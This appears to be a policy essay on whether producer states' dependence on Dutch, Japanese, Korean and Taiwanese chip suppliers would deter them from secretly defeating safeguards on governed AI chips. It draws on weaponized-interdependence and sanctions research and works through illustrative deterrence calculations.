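# Whether chip-producing states' dependence on each other would deter tampering with governed AI chips

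## What tampering by a producer state means, and how dependence could punish it

Governed AI chips are AI processors with agreed safeguards that other states rely on, such as reporting the chip's location or refusing certain kinds of work. No international agreement on such chips is in force, though researchers have been designing the parts of one. One difficulty is that the states subject to the safeguards would include those whose firms make the chips. American firms design most of the leading chips, a Taiwanese firm fabricates them, and Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms supply machines, materials and memory that buyers cannot soon replace. If one of these producer states secretly defeated the safeguards and the others found out, they could in principle stop supplying it. It is an open question whether they would, and whether that prospect would deter a producer state from tampering.

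### Governed chips and two ways to tamper with them

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state which limits its AI programme while its rivals continue theirs may be at a strategic disadvantage, so states may refuse limits they cannot check. Large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips running for months, which makes the chips a natural place to check compliance. One design for a governed chip, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), adds a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor that can verify what the chip has been doing or enforce a set of rules on it. The rules might cover the chip's approximate location or the total computing power used to train a model.

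Most of this is still only proposed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded twenty hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Location reporting is closer to becoming law. *The Closing Window* (2026) includes a proposal that new chips should work only if they can prove their location. In the United States, the Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills in contention for the Senate's defence bill in November 2026, would require some way of tracking advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the act's mandates "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, a member of the association and the leading designer of AI chips, privately told a cosponsor that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite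 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill is aimed at smuggling to China. A safeguard that one government imposes on its exports gives other governments no assurance about that government's own conduct, which an international agreement would have to provide.

Tampering here means that a state, or someone acting for it, secretly defeats the safeguards or builds in a hidden weakness. It takes two forms, which harm different parties.

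A state can defeat the safeguards on its own chips so that it can do what the agreement forbids while everyone else abstains. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect some governments to see a strategic benefit in cheating, so they treat well-resourced states as the main threat to any verification scheme. The number of chips a state would have to compromise depends on the rule it wants to break. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that escaping limits on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips, whereas violations of rules on deployment could begin with a few. Any state that owns enough chips might try this, whether or not it makes them. It would wrong the other parties to the agreement by making them less secure, even though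 it had not touched their property.

A state can also plant a weakness in chips that others use. Producer states are best placed to do this, because it requires a role in designing or manufacturing the chips. The weakness might let the state watch foreign users, interfere with their chips, or escape rules that still bind them. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside the chip. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar suspicion about software, the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. That remains speculation, but it shows that doubts about a producer can persist however closely the product is inspected.

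Which states are harmed by tampering affects which states will punish it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, observed that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. He concluded that when cheating does not endanger a treaty partner, there may be no coalition willing to enforce the treaty. By that reasoning, the Dutch and South Korean governments would have more reason to punish tampering if it left a hidden weakness in chips running in their own countries' data centres than if it affected only data centres in Virginia, when their main reason to act would be to uphold the treaty.

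### Why formal penalties would not reach a great power

The risk of detection will not stop a potential violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, argued this in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), during the debate over a nuclear test ban. Work on governed chips has mostly left those consequences aside. Scher and Thiergart put enforcement outside their scope. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, study only the technical mechanisms, not the institutions that would penalise violations. Aarne and Petrie assume that some form of retaliation can deter any attack that others can detect. The retaliation they describe for one type of agreement is mainly that other states would stop complying too.

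Existing treaties are a poor model for formal penalties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a violator can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology and face referral to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar system for AI, with trade restrictions on violators. But five states, including the United States and China, can veto the Council's decisions. The UN Charter bars a member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party, but this does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to peace. The National (2025) describes how permanent members have used that gap to shield themselves and their allies. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a condemnation of its own invasion of Ukraine, a veto that *Legal Issues Surrounding Veto Use and Aggression* (2023) treats as a case of a state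 blocking judgment on its own aggression. Governments acting outside the Council imposed the heavy sanctions that followed.

A treaty on AI could set up its own enforcement body, but that body would face the same difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement that provides for sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and the inputs for making them. Its governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, because no agreement could work without them. That is realistic, but it means that the two states with the most to gain from cheating would also judge cases of cheating. Roberts saw reason for hope in 2001 because the worst violators of the day were isolated states, such as Iraq and North Korea, that the major powers could unite against.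 Tampering by a producer state would be a different and perhaps harder case than any he had in mind.

If formal penalties fail, any punishment has to come from states acting on their own authority. The states best placed to punish a chip producer are those it buys from. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have no Security Council veto, and Taiwan has no seat in the United Nations, but each is home to firms that the American chip industry cannot do without.

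### From dependence to coercion

American firms lead in designing AI chips and the software used to design them. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates almost all of the most advanced chips and dominates the packaging that joins processor and memory. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. The high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American firm Micron is the third producer. Japanese firms are prominent in wafers and specialised chemicals. Koopmanschap and Barten see this concentration as a way to track every new chip from the factory onwards and, if necessary, halt production. Other states could also use it to punish a producer state that tampered with chips, since, as Aarne and Petrie note, no single state has a complete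 domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

The standard account of how a state turns such a position into power is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman. It describes the world economy as networks of connected nodes, such as banks, internet exchanges and firms, in which the nodes with far more ties than the rest are hubs. Farrell and Newman argue that globalisation concentrates ties in hubs, whereas an earlier generation of liberal writers had expected it to disperse power across many connections. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. Many services become more valuable as more people use them, large providers can often work more cheaply, and firms at the centre learn faster because more information reaches them. Hubs persist because a user who leaves without the others is worse off. Businesses built the hubs in pursuit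 of efficiency and market power, without any government planning them, and states later discovered how to use them.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a rival system owned by a New York bank. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries depended on it.

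Farrell and Newman describe two ways states can exploit a hub. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few observers could see everyone, is the ability to watch what flows through the hub. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, a copy of which was held in a data centre in Virginia, and searched them for terrorist financing. The chokepoint effect is the ability to stop the flow. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and itself worried about Iran's nuclear programme, barred SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks. SWIFT cut them off, and restoring the connection became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear negotiations. A producer state that plants a weakness in exported chips is seeking, among other things, a panopticon effect, and a supplier state that responds by cutting off supplies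 is using a chokepoint.

A state that holds a hub can use it to collect information or cut others off only if it meets two conditions. It must have physical or legal authority over the hub, and where several states share that authority they may have to act together. It also needs laws and agencies that can compel a firm to hand over information or refuse a customer. Farrell and Newman use the internet to show that a state can meet one condition but not the other. American territory holds many of the internet's most important hubs, and American agencies had the powers to collect data from them. But the government lacked comparable legal tools for making technology companies shut other countries out, and several administrations preferred an open network for commercial and political reasons. The United States therefore conducted surveillance on a vast scale but hardly used the hubs to cut countries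 off. Europe had authority over SWIFT, but it had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and could act only when its member states agreed unanimously.

Farrell and Newman built the theory of weaponized interdependence on finance and the internet. They mention chips only in passing, observing that the American decision to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from global supply chains led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Some of the theory applies well to chips, because their manufacture rewards scale and accumulated experience. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, suggests that technologies with massive fixed costs are generally harder for a newcomer to disrupt. He also separates dependence on a network from the ordinary dependence of one state on another, which is easier to escape because other partners exist, and he warns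 against calling every trade dispute an instance of weaponization. Under his distinction, a manufacturing step that only one firm in the world can perform creates network dependence, but a material with several possible suppliers may create only the ordinary kind.

The theory also fits chips less closely because the chip supply chain has several hubs, in different countries, that buy from one another. SWIFT is a single hub, and the banks that remained in it could do without Iran. In the chip chain, ASML's machines contain American components, and Korean memory makers sell to American chip designers. A supplier state that cut off the United States would therefore lose one of its own suppliers and one of its largest customers. This lends some support to the older liberal view. Farrell and Newman cite Joseph Nye's argument that "entanglement" restrains cyberattacks, because a state whose systems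 depend on those of others may injure itself by attacking them. The entanglement that exposes a tampering state to punishment might likewise restrain the states that would have to punish it. Both conditions in the theory also concern what a state is able to do, and Drezner points to a chapter by Michael Mastanduno in the same volume on how the opportunity to exploit a hub and the willingness to do so often do not coincide.

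### A yardstick for deterrence

Iklé's condition translates into a short inequality, which keeps ability and willingness apart. Suppose that a state gains G by tampering. Other states detect it with probability d. If they do, the suppliers act with probability a, and their action costs the state C. The expected cost is the product of the last three, and the threat deters tampering when

**d × a × C > G**

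Suppose the chance of detection is one half (d = 0.5), and the state would gain 10 from tampering but lose 100 if its suppliers acted, with both measured in the same unit. The expected loss is then 50 × a, which exceeds the gain only if a is greater than 0.2. To be deterred, the state would have to believe there was more than a one-in-five chance that its suppliers would act. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppliers need not be certain, or even likely, to act for dependence to deter tampering, provided that the damage they could do is large relative to the gain.

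In general, deterrence requires a to exceed G ÷ (d × C). Since a is a probability and cannot be greater than one, some combinations of the other terms make deterrence impossible. With the same cost and gain but a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected cost would only equal the gain even if suppliers were certain to act. If detection stayed at one half and the cost fell from 100 to 15, the expected cost could never exceed 7.5, which is less than the gain of 10.

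A supply cut would also have to leave the tampering state worse off than if it had never cheated. If the penalty only takes back the gain, so that C equals G, the left side cannot exceed the right, however good the detection and however resolute the suppliers. Iklé saw the same problem in military countermeasures that only restore the position before the violation. As Roberts quotes him, the cheater's attitude to those is "heads you lose, tails we're even".

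The letters stand for beliefs, because deterrence depends on what a government expects when it decides. A state convinced that its allies will never act will treat a as zero, even if it is mistaken. The terms are also interdependent. Clear proof of tampering makes it easier for suppliers to act, so better detection can raise a as well as d. A more drastic supply cut raises C but hurts the supplier more, which may lower a. Timing also complicates the calculation, since the state might gain from tampering within months but feel the supply cut only as its stocks ran down.

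C covers only what suppliers impose. Aarne and Petrie model a different deterrent, in which two rival blocs keep an agreement because cheating, once detected, would restart a dangerous race between them. Their model includes no third country. Where fear of that race is strong, it adds to the left side of the inequality, and a state might refrain from tampering even if its suppliers would do nothing. They also find the outcome very sensitive to how highly a state values winning the race. G is also very sensitive to this, and outsiders know less about G than about any other term. A government that expected a secret lead in AI to bring lasting dominance might value that gain above any loss of chips, memory or machines.

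## The case that a state caught tampering would pay

The optimistic view is that a producer state has too much to lose by tampering with chips. It buys machines, memory and fabrication that it cannot supply for itself, and it would need them most during the contest it was trying to win by tampering. The arguments for this view come from writing on trade and war, and on how smaller countries might keep their access to advanced AI. None of them is about chip tampering, so each needs further assumptions before it applies.

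### Costs that arise without a punisher

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the American political scientists who developed the theory of interdependence in the 1970s, accepted that a state is open to pressure if it imports something it cannot readily replace, but they stressed that this vulnerability usually runs in both directions. In their later work, as Farrell and Newman summarise it, they rejected the picture of globalisation as an American hub with dependent spokes and expected lopsided relationships to even out over time. This only partly supports the optimistic view. If even the United States depends on others, it has something to lose by cheating them. But Keohane and Nye also concluded that mutual dependence makes coercion less effective, and this would include coercion of a state that had cheated.

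Nye's later idea of entanglement avoids this difficulty because it does not require anyone to coerce the offender. A state that would harm itself by attacking may hold back even if its target has no defences and would not retaliate. Nye gives an example from 2009, when the People's Liberation Army wanted China to sell part of its dollar holdings in response to American arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank objected that China would lose heavily, and the government took the bank's side.

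Chips could entangle a producer state in a similar way. American firms sell AI chips around the world, and if a hidden weakness in them came to light, foreign buyers might look elsewhere without waiting for their governments to act. Call this loss E. It adds to whatever suppliers impose, so the condition for deterrence becomes

**d × (a × C + E) > G**

In the earlier example, deterrence required more than a 20% chance that suppliers would act. If the state would lose 10 from broken trust alone, as much as it stood to gain, that threshold falls to 10%.

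E is likely to be large only for some kinds of tampering. A state that defeats the safeguards on its own chips has not sold anyone a defective product, so its customers have less reason to leave. Even buyers of compromised chips could leave only if they had another supplier, and sales would continue as before while the weakness remained secret. Nye himself thought that a precise attack on a minor economic target might do the attacker little harm if nobody retaliated, and that a state as isolated as North Korea might have little to fear from entanglement.

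CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026) describes an opposing tradition, in which the realist scholars Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin argue that interdependence makes states vulnerable and that this vulnerability leads to conflict. The paper accepts that dependence creates weaknesses others can exploit, and cites Europe's reliance on Russian gas before February 2022. Those who expect suppliers to punish tampering are relying on the same weakness, so their argument requires that the tampering state cannot easily find another seller or take what it needs.

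### Irreplaceable goods and interlocking chokepoints

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that states are deterred when they depend on a good that has no substitute and that conquest cannot secure, and that advanced chips create this dependence. On this account, the volume of trade between two states is a poor guide to whether it will keep them at peace. Russia sold a great deal of energy to Europe, yet it invaded Ukraine and then redirected its exports with manageable disruption. Trade in oil or farmland may even tempt an aggressor, who can capture the territory and keep the resource. By this reasoning, a country that exports $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics is in a stronger position than one that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel.

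Their main case is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Pham and Scholten think the reason for restraint is that TSMC's factories depend on foreign suppliers. The usual "silicon shield" explanation is that losing the factories would do the world too much harm. If TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its factories would be worth seizing. But its most advanced lines need American design software, Japanese chemicals and ASML's machines. Those machines in turn need mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German firms. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) describe a similar division of labour, in which the Japanese firms Shin-Etsu Chemical, SUMCO and Tokyo Electron lead in materials and wafer-processing equipment. An invader who captured the factories would still lack these foreign supplies.

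Pham and Scholten call the arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. If any one of these firms drops out, the supply chain breaks. This suggests that each supplier state could do serious damage by itself, which makes the argument attractive to anyone hoping to deter tampering.

The evidence comes from *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), a study in the *Review of International Political Economy*. It uses qualitative comparative analysis to examine all international crises and whether they escalated, and adds a case study of chips in the relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. The method codes each case by the conditions present, such as a type of trade tie, and looks for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome. The study finds that global value chains, in which production is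 spread across several countries, on the whole make conflict less likely. The method does not estimate how much a given degree of dependence lowers the chance of conflict, so the study gives no figure for a or C.

The study's design limits what it can show about tampering. It looks at crises that had already begun, but if a state were deterred from tampering, there would be no crisis to count. The mechanism it proposes, that a conqueror cannot appropriate the upstream inputs, also does not apply when no state is attempting conquest. The study's narrower point about substitutes might still apply, since a state that cannot replace an input is exposed to its loss, whatever the reason.

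Pham and Scholten warn that American export controls have pushed China to replace foreign inputs, so that China would now have less to lose by going to war. They want controls to have narrow targets and clear conditions for removal. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, argues that when many governments build up chokepoint power at once, each feels threatened by the others and responds in kind, which leaves them all less secure. A threat reserved for one named offence, such as tampering with governed chips, would give the United States less reason to escape its dependence than a threat that could be used in any trade dispute.

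### What suppliers could ask of Washington

A second group of writers is more interested in bargaining than in peace. They ask how middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which do not build the most capable AI models, can avoid losing access to them. That danger became concrete on 13 June 2026, when, according to the Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*, the US Commerce Department gave the American AI company Anthropic ninety minutes' notice to restrict access to two of its best models.

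An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues that the United States needs its allies' chips and their diplomatic and military support because of its rivalry with China. Nobody knows which of the two will first develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or which would win the industrial expansion that followed. The allies can make their help conditional on continued access to American AI, but only if they have a credible alternative, and the only one the essay identifies is China. Ultimately, they would have to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. According to the essay, such a threat is well outside mainstream politics today, but attitudes are likely to shift as more people recognise how powerful AI is becoming. The essay also predicts that the allies' leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

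The threat is stronger if the allies control something the United States lacks. Anton Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that a country which protects its own second-best AI industry ends up with little to offer the leading powers, and would do better to specialise in goods that complement frontier AI. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he applies this to a group of allies that want to build their own frontier model, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years, and need American chips to do it. They could offer the United States exclusive access to Dutch lithography machines, Korean high-bandwidth memory and other equipment, and ask to buy some of the finished chips in return. The United States would prefer to keep all the chips, but would rather share them than face a reduced supply or see the equipment go to China.

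Leicht also wants the allies to put pressure on both Nvidia and the US government, because a company that stood to lose its inputs would have a reason to lobby for a settlement. Fear of a supply cut could give an American chip designer a commercial motive to resist a secret government request to weaken its products, but this would not help if the government tampered with the chips without asking the company.

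Leicht does not think the allied project is likely, and would rather see the allies and the United States integrate their industries. He also does not think control over chip inputs is enough protection. The United States could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence, and he sees no solution to that within AI policy.

Judith Dada, writing in *The Economist* after the June restrictions, proposed that the countries holding chokepoints bargain together. guywj describes such a coalition in *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht. The Netherlands would contribute ASML, South Korea memory, Japan equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise. Each asset is fragile alone, but a coalition would have more ways to answer American pressure. It would also cost far less than Leicht's project, because the assets already exist. guywj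 concedes that Washington might pick off the members one by one.

For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the negotiations of 2022–2024, in which the United States wanted the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China. Dylan concludes that one chokepoint, ASML, gave the Dutch little leverage on its own. None of the former US officials named the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying tougher measures. The Dutch did appear to win something at first, when Washington restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022 and a senior US official publicly called this a "down payment" towards allied cooperation.

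Dylan concludes from this case that a middle power has leverage only under demanding conditions. It must control something that the leading power cannot easily replace, and whose loss would hurt the leading power more than the middle power. It must also be able to withstand retaliation for long enough to matter. ASML is hard to replace but probably does not meet the other conditions, which Dada's coalition might help to meet. Still, the Dutch were bargaining over their own exports and had not caught the United States breaking an agreement. The case shows that American officials had little fear of Dutch retaliation in an ordinary dispute, but not how they would judge the risk after serious wrongdoing.

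### Whether one refusal would be enough

A tampering state may depend on several suppliers, and it cannot be sure that every one of them will stay passive. This suggests a simple calculation. Suppose that four suppliers, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, would each cut off the United States with a probability of only 0.1. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them acts is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. The chance that at least one acts is

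**1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34**

In the earlier example, without any loss from damaged trust, deterrence needed the probability that suppliers would act to be above 0.2. A single supplier with a probability of 0.1 would not deter the state, because the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5, against a gain of 10. With four such suppliers, the expected loss rises to about 17. Each of the four would need a probability of only about 0.054 to reach the threshold. Adding Germany, the home of Zeiss and Trumpf, as a fifth supplier at 0.1 would raise the chance that at least one acts to 41%. So a state might be deterred even if each supplier, taken alone, would very probably do nothing.

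The result depends heavily on the assumption that the suppliers decide independently, which is hard to defend. The four governments would see much the same evidence and fear the same American reaction. Suppose there is an 80% chance that these shared doubts stop all four, and that otherwise each acts independently with a probability of 0.5. Each supplier's overall probability of acting is still 0.1, but the chance that at least one acts is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 19%, which is just below the threshold. If the four always moved together, the chance would be 10%, the same as with one supplier. Each government might also leave it to the others to act, in which case each one's probability of acting would fall as the number of suppliers grew.

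The calculation also assumes that one refusal does enough damage. At a 34% chance of action, a lone supplier would have to inflict a loss of at least 58, on the scale where the gain is 10. Pham and Scholten's claim that any missing link breaks the chain supports this assumption, but the links differ. If South Korea withheld its memory, the American firm Micron would still produce some. Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals go to factories such as TSMC's, so to hurt American chip designers, the Dutch or Japanese might have to cut off supplies to a Taiwanese factory that had done nothing wrong. A further difficulty is how quickly each refusal would hurt.

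Dada's proposal assumes the opposite about how suppliers behave. If one refusal is enough, deterrence works best when the suppliers decide separately, because the tampering state escapes only if none of the four refuses. If only a joint refusal would do enough damage, separate decisions are almost useless. Four independent suppliers, each with a 0.1 chance of refusing, would all refuse in one case in ten thousand, while suppliers bound to act together would do so in one case in ten. A coalition therefore makes it less likely that any supplier refuses, but much more likely that all of them do.

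### From war and access to tampering

After an invasion of Taiwan, much of the supply chain might stop whether or not governments agreed on a response. Tampering would leave factories running and orders in place, so a supplier government would have to deliberately interrupt profitable peacetime trade with the country that may also protect it. Pham and Scholten believe their argument could extend to measures short of war, though they expect it to work best against full-scale conflict. They make this conditional on policymakers credibly signaling which acts will trigger retaliation and which reversals they will reward. For tampering, supplier governments would have to tell Washington in advance what counts as a violation and what would end a supply cut.

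Their argument is also about China, which is outside the group of allied suppliers. The United States belongs to that group. To punish it, its suppliers would have to use the same links against a partner that they use to restrain China, and some of those links run through American firms. The deterrent could work against the United States only if the suppliers were willing to split the group, at least for a time.

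The bargaining arguments make a different assumption about what suppliers would gain. A government that withholds machines to secure access to AI gets something valuable if it succeeds, while one that punishes past tampering bears the losses from the supply cut and may gain only a better chance that nobody cheats again. The difference is smaller if the suppliers use the cut to reach a settlement, under which deliveries resume once the offender restores the safeguards and lets others inspect them. That looks much more like the bargains that Forethought and Leicht describe, but it requires a government that has just deceived the suppliers to prove to them that the repair is genuine.

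Forethought's argument also assumes an active race with China, whereas states would adopt governed chips partly to restrain such a race. While an agreement held, the United States would need its allies' chips less urgently. If the discovery of tampering broke the agreement, the race might resume, and American demand for chips would rise just as suppliers were deciding whether to withhold them. Cutting supply then would hurt the United States most and help China most. Suppliers would do this only if they worried about an American lead won by cheating at least as much as a Chinese lead, and they would have to act before the American lead let the United States do without their chips.

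## The case that allies would never impose the cost

Sceptics accept that a supply cut could hurt the United States but doubt that any government able to order one would do so. Each supplier state relies on Washington for defence as well as trade, and each could hope that another would act first. If the sceptics are right, *a* in the deterrence inequality is close to zero, and the size of *C* hardly matters.

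### One chokepoint against many

Farrell and Newman argue that hubs create a lasting imbalance of power, whereas Keohane and Nye expected lopsided dependence to even out. Most hubs are in advanced economies, above all the United States, partly because American and other Western firms dominated innovation during the latest wave of globalisation. A state with one chokepoint therefore has less power than a state with several, even if neither can replace what the other sells.

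The United States was able to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips even though the chip industry's hubs are in several countries. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, mapped the industry as four linked networks: design, raw materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips. They found the United States marginal in all but design, and in 2019 it accounted for only 13% of world trade in assembled chips. They argue that it could still restrict Huawei because control of one network can give a state a chokepoint in another. American firms dominate the most knowledge-intensive work, so Washington can influence who receives chips that other countries make.

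The supplier states' position is weaker than a list of their assets would suggest. The Netherlands can withhold ASML's machines, but ASML depends on the United States to make its EUV machines. Dylan points out that ASML makes them under a licence from the US Department of Energy and gets their light source from its subsidiary in San Diego. He concludes that the United States could outdo the Dutch at every stage of an escalating dispute.

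The asymmetry argument is about who would win a fight. Dylan accepts that the Dutch could cause the United States significant pain, though they would lose ASML's business by doing so. The argument therefore lowers *a* but barely changes *C*. A weaker state can still deter a stronger one if it is willing to lose the fight, so the sceptical case depends on what a supplier would give up by starting one.

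### What a supplier would weigh

Let V be the value to a supplier of upholding the rule against tampering, L its own lost sales, r the probability that the United States retaliates, and R the damage if it does. The supplier acts only if

**V > L + r × R**

All of these terms seem to weigh more heavily against acting when the offender also protects the supplier. V is smaller because the supplier shares some of the offender's aims. If the United States defeated the safeguards on its own chips to get ahead of China, a government that relies on American forces might regret the treaty breach but still welcome the American lead.

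L is larger because the suppliers have already given up some other customers. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, and the Dutch government later restricted ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines too. China provided 29% of ASML's sales in 2023. As sales to China shrink, ASML depends more on the United States and its partners, the customers it would lose in a dispute with Washington.

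Mertens's *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* provides some evidence on r. It covers sanctions begun between 1945 and 2005, and counts as retaliation any sanctions the target imposed in return within a year. The predicted chance of retaliation was about 1% when the sanctioning side's GDP was more than a hundred times the target's, and about 12% when it was less than a third of the target's. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each have a GDP well below a third of that of the United States.

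Whether a 12% risk is tolerable depends on R. If V is 10 and L is 4, a supplier facing r = 0.12 would act unless it stood to lose 50 or more from retaliation. At r = 0.5, a loss of 12 would be enough to stop it. A state that could lose its military protection might face a much larger R than the typical country in Mertens's data, and r might be higher in a dispute over the lead in AI. *Coercive Diplomacy and Economic Sanctions Reciprocity*, which also uses historical sanctions data, found that targets were more likely to retaliate if they were wealthier, less democratic or more dependent on trade with the sanctioning state. The dependence that gives a supplier its leverage may therefore also make retaliation more likely.

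Mertens's data also show that "never" is too strong. They include 494 episodes in which a weaker side threatened or imposed sanctions on a stronger one, 161 of them against the United States. But many sanctions concern ordinary trade disputes, and the count does not separate allies from other states. Mertens also finds that weaker states are less likely to carry out their threats.

### Waiting for another supplier to act

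Every party to the agreement would benefit if one supplier punished tampering, but that supplier would bear most of the cost. Each supplier therefore has a reason to leave the job to another, which political scientists call buck-passing. Suppose the whole cost of acting, K = L + r × R, is 8, V is 10, and one refusal is enough to uphold the rule. A sole supplier would act, because V is greater than K. With four suppliers, each would prefer to avoid the cost and let another refuse.

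Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma. If the four are alike and cannot agree on who should go first, each acts with a probability p that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting. Acting is worth V − K. Waiting is worth V if at least one of the other three acts, and nothing otherwise. Setting the two equal gives

**(1 − p)³ = K ÷ V = 0.8**

so p is about 0.07, and the chance that at least one of the four acts is about 26%. With only two suppliers it would be 36%. When suppliers ignored one another, as in the earlier calculation, adding more of them strengthened deterrence. Here it weakens deterrence, because each has more people to wait for.

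A 26% chance would still exceed the 20% threshold from the earlier example. But all four suppliers face pressure from Washington. If it raised K from 8 to 9 for each of them, the chance would fall to 13%, and at 10 none would act. If the suppliers were already close to staying out, Washington could keep them out without threatening any of them with ruin.

A state that waits may also gain new business. The Japanese firm Nikon competes with ASML in DUV machines, so a Dutch refusal to sell them could send orders to Japan.

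Exporters have overcome this problem before. In the 1973 oil embargo, Mertens's example, Arab states agreed through their producers' organisation to cut output by at least 5% a month, which reduced each state's temptation to sell more while the others sold less. The United States responded with diplomacy and domestic energy measures, not sanctions. The chip suppliers have no comparable organisation, and their shared security ties depend on the United States.

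### Drezner's paradox

Governments are generally slower to sanction allies than adversaries, according to Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*. His explanation is that both sides think about future disputes as well as immediate costs. A government facing an adversary will accept losses if the adversary loses slightly more, but the adversary will resist, because giving way now would weaken it next time. Allies expect fewer conflicts. The state considering sanctions has less reason to hurt itself for a relative advantage, so it acts only if the target would lose a great deal and it would lose little itself. Once it does act, the target can afford to concede. The theory predicts four outcomes:

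| Gap between the target's costs and the sanctioning state's costs | Allies | Adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Small | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

A supply cut against the United States probably belongs in the lower left cell, because it would be expensive for both sides.

Drezner contrasts two cases from the early 1990s. UN sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product but did not get it out of Kuwait. The United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over settlement building, and in August 1992 a new Israeli government agreed to a freeze. He also uses statistical tests, as well as case studies of Russia's dealings with the other former Soviet republics and of American efforts to stop nuclear programmes in the two Koreas. In the Israeli and South Korean cases, the United States was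 pressing a state it protected, so they provide little evidence about whether a protector would give way to its clients, which punishment of the United States would require.

Later tests have given little support to the more hopeful half of the theory, that sanctions work better against allies. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies that disagreed on whether sanctions against allies were more successful, less successful or no different. They suspected that the results depended on which other factors each researcher included. Using 842 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions from 1971 to 2000, they ran a regression for every combination of eighteen possible causes of success, 262,143 in all. A formal alliance had no systematic effect. Severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were the only robust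 predictors of success for both threats and imposed sanctions.

These results cover only cases in which a government threatened or imposed sanctions. They cannot test the claim that allies hesitate to start, because governments that stayed silent do not appear in the data. That claim alone is enough for the sceptics' case, and Drezner's own statistical tests remain the more direct evidence for it. The results somewhat weaken the optimists' expectation that an ally would quickly back down, but the finding about costs supports the optimists if a supply cut would be as damaging as they believe.

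### ASML as a test case

Two essays apply the sceptical argument to the Netherlands. Dylan chose ASML because it is about as strong a chokepoint as a middle power could have. If it gives little leverage, weaker chokepoints should give even less. The former officials he interviewed largely agreed that, without American pressure, the Dutch would not have restricted DUV exports when they did.

Dylan also asked why Washington had not used the foreign direct product rule sooner to force allies to cooperate. The rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The main reason was the Biden administration's commitment to its alliances. Some officials also worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. Several wished they had moved faster, and one said it was "hard to see the Dutch winning out" in a cycle of retaliation.

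The interviews are the best direct evidence of how American officials judged an ally's chokepoint. However, they cover only one negotiation, under an administration unusually reluctant to coerce its allies. An administration with less regard for alliances might have been even less restrained. The worry about designing out American parts supports the opposite view, because allies could replace those parts gradually, through ordinary purchasing decisions, without any government announcing a punishment.

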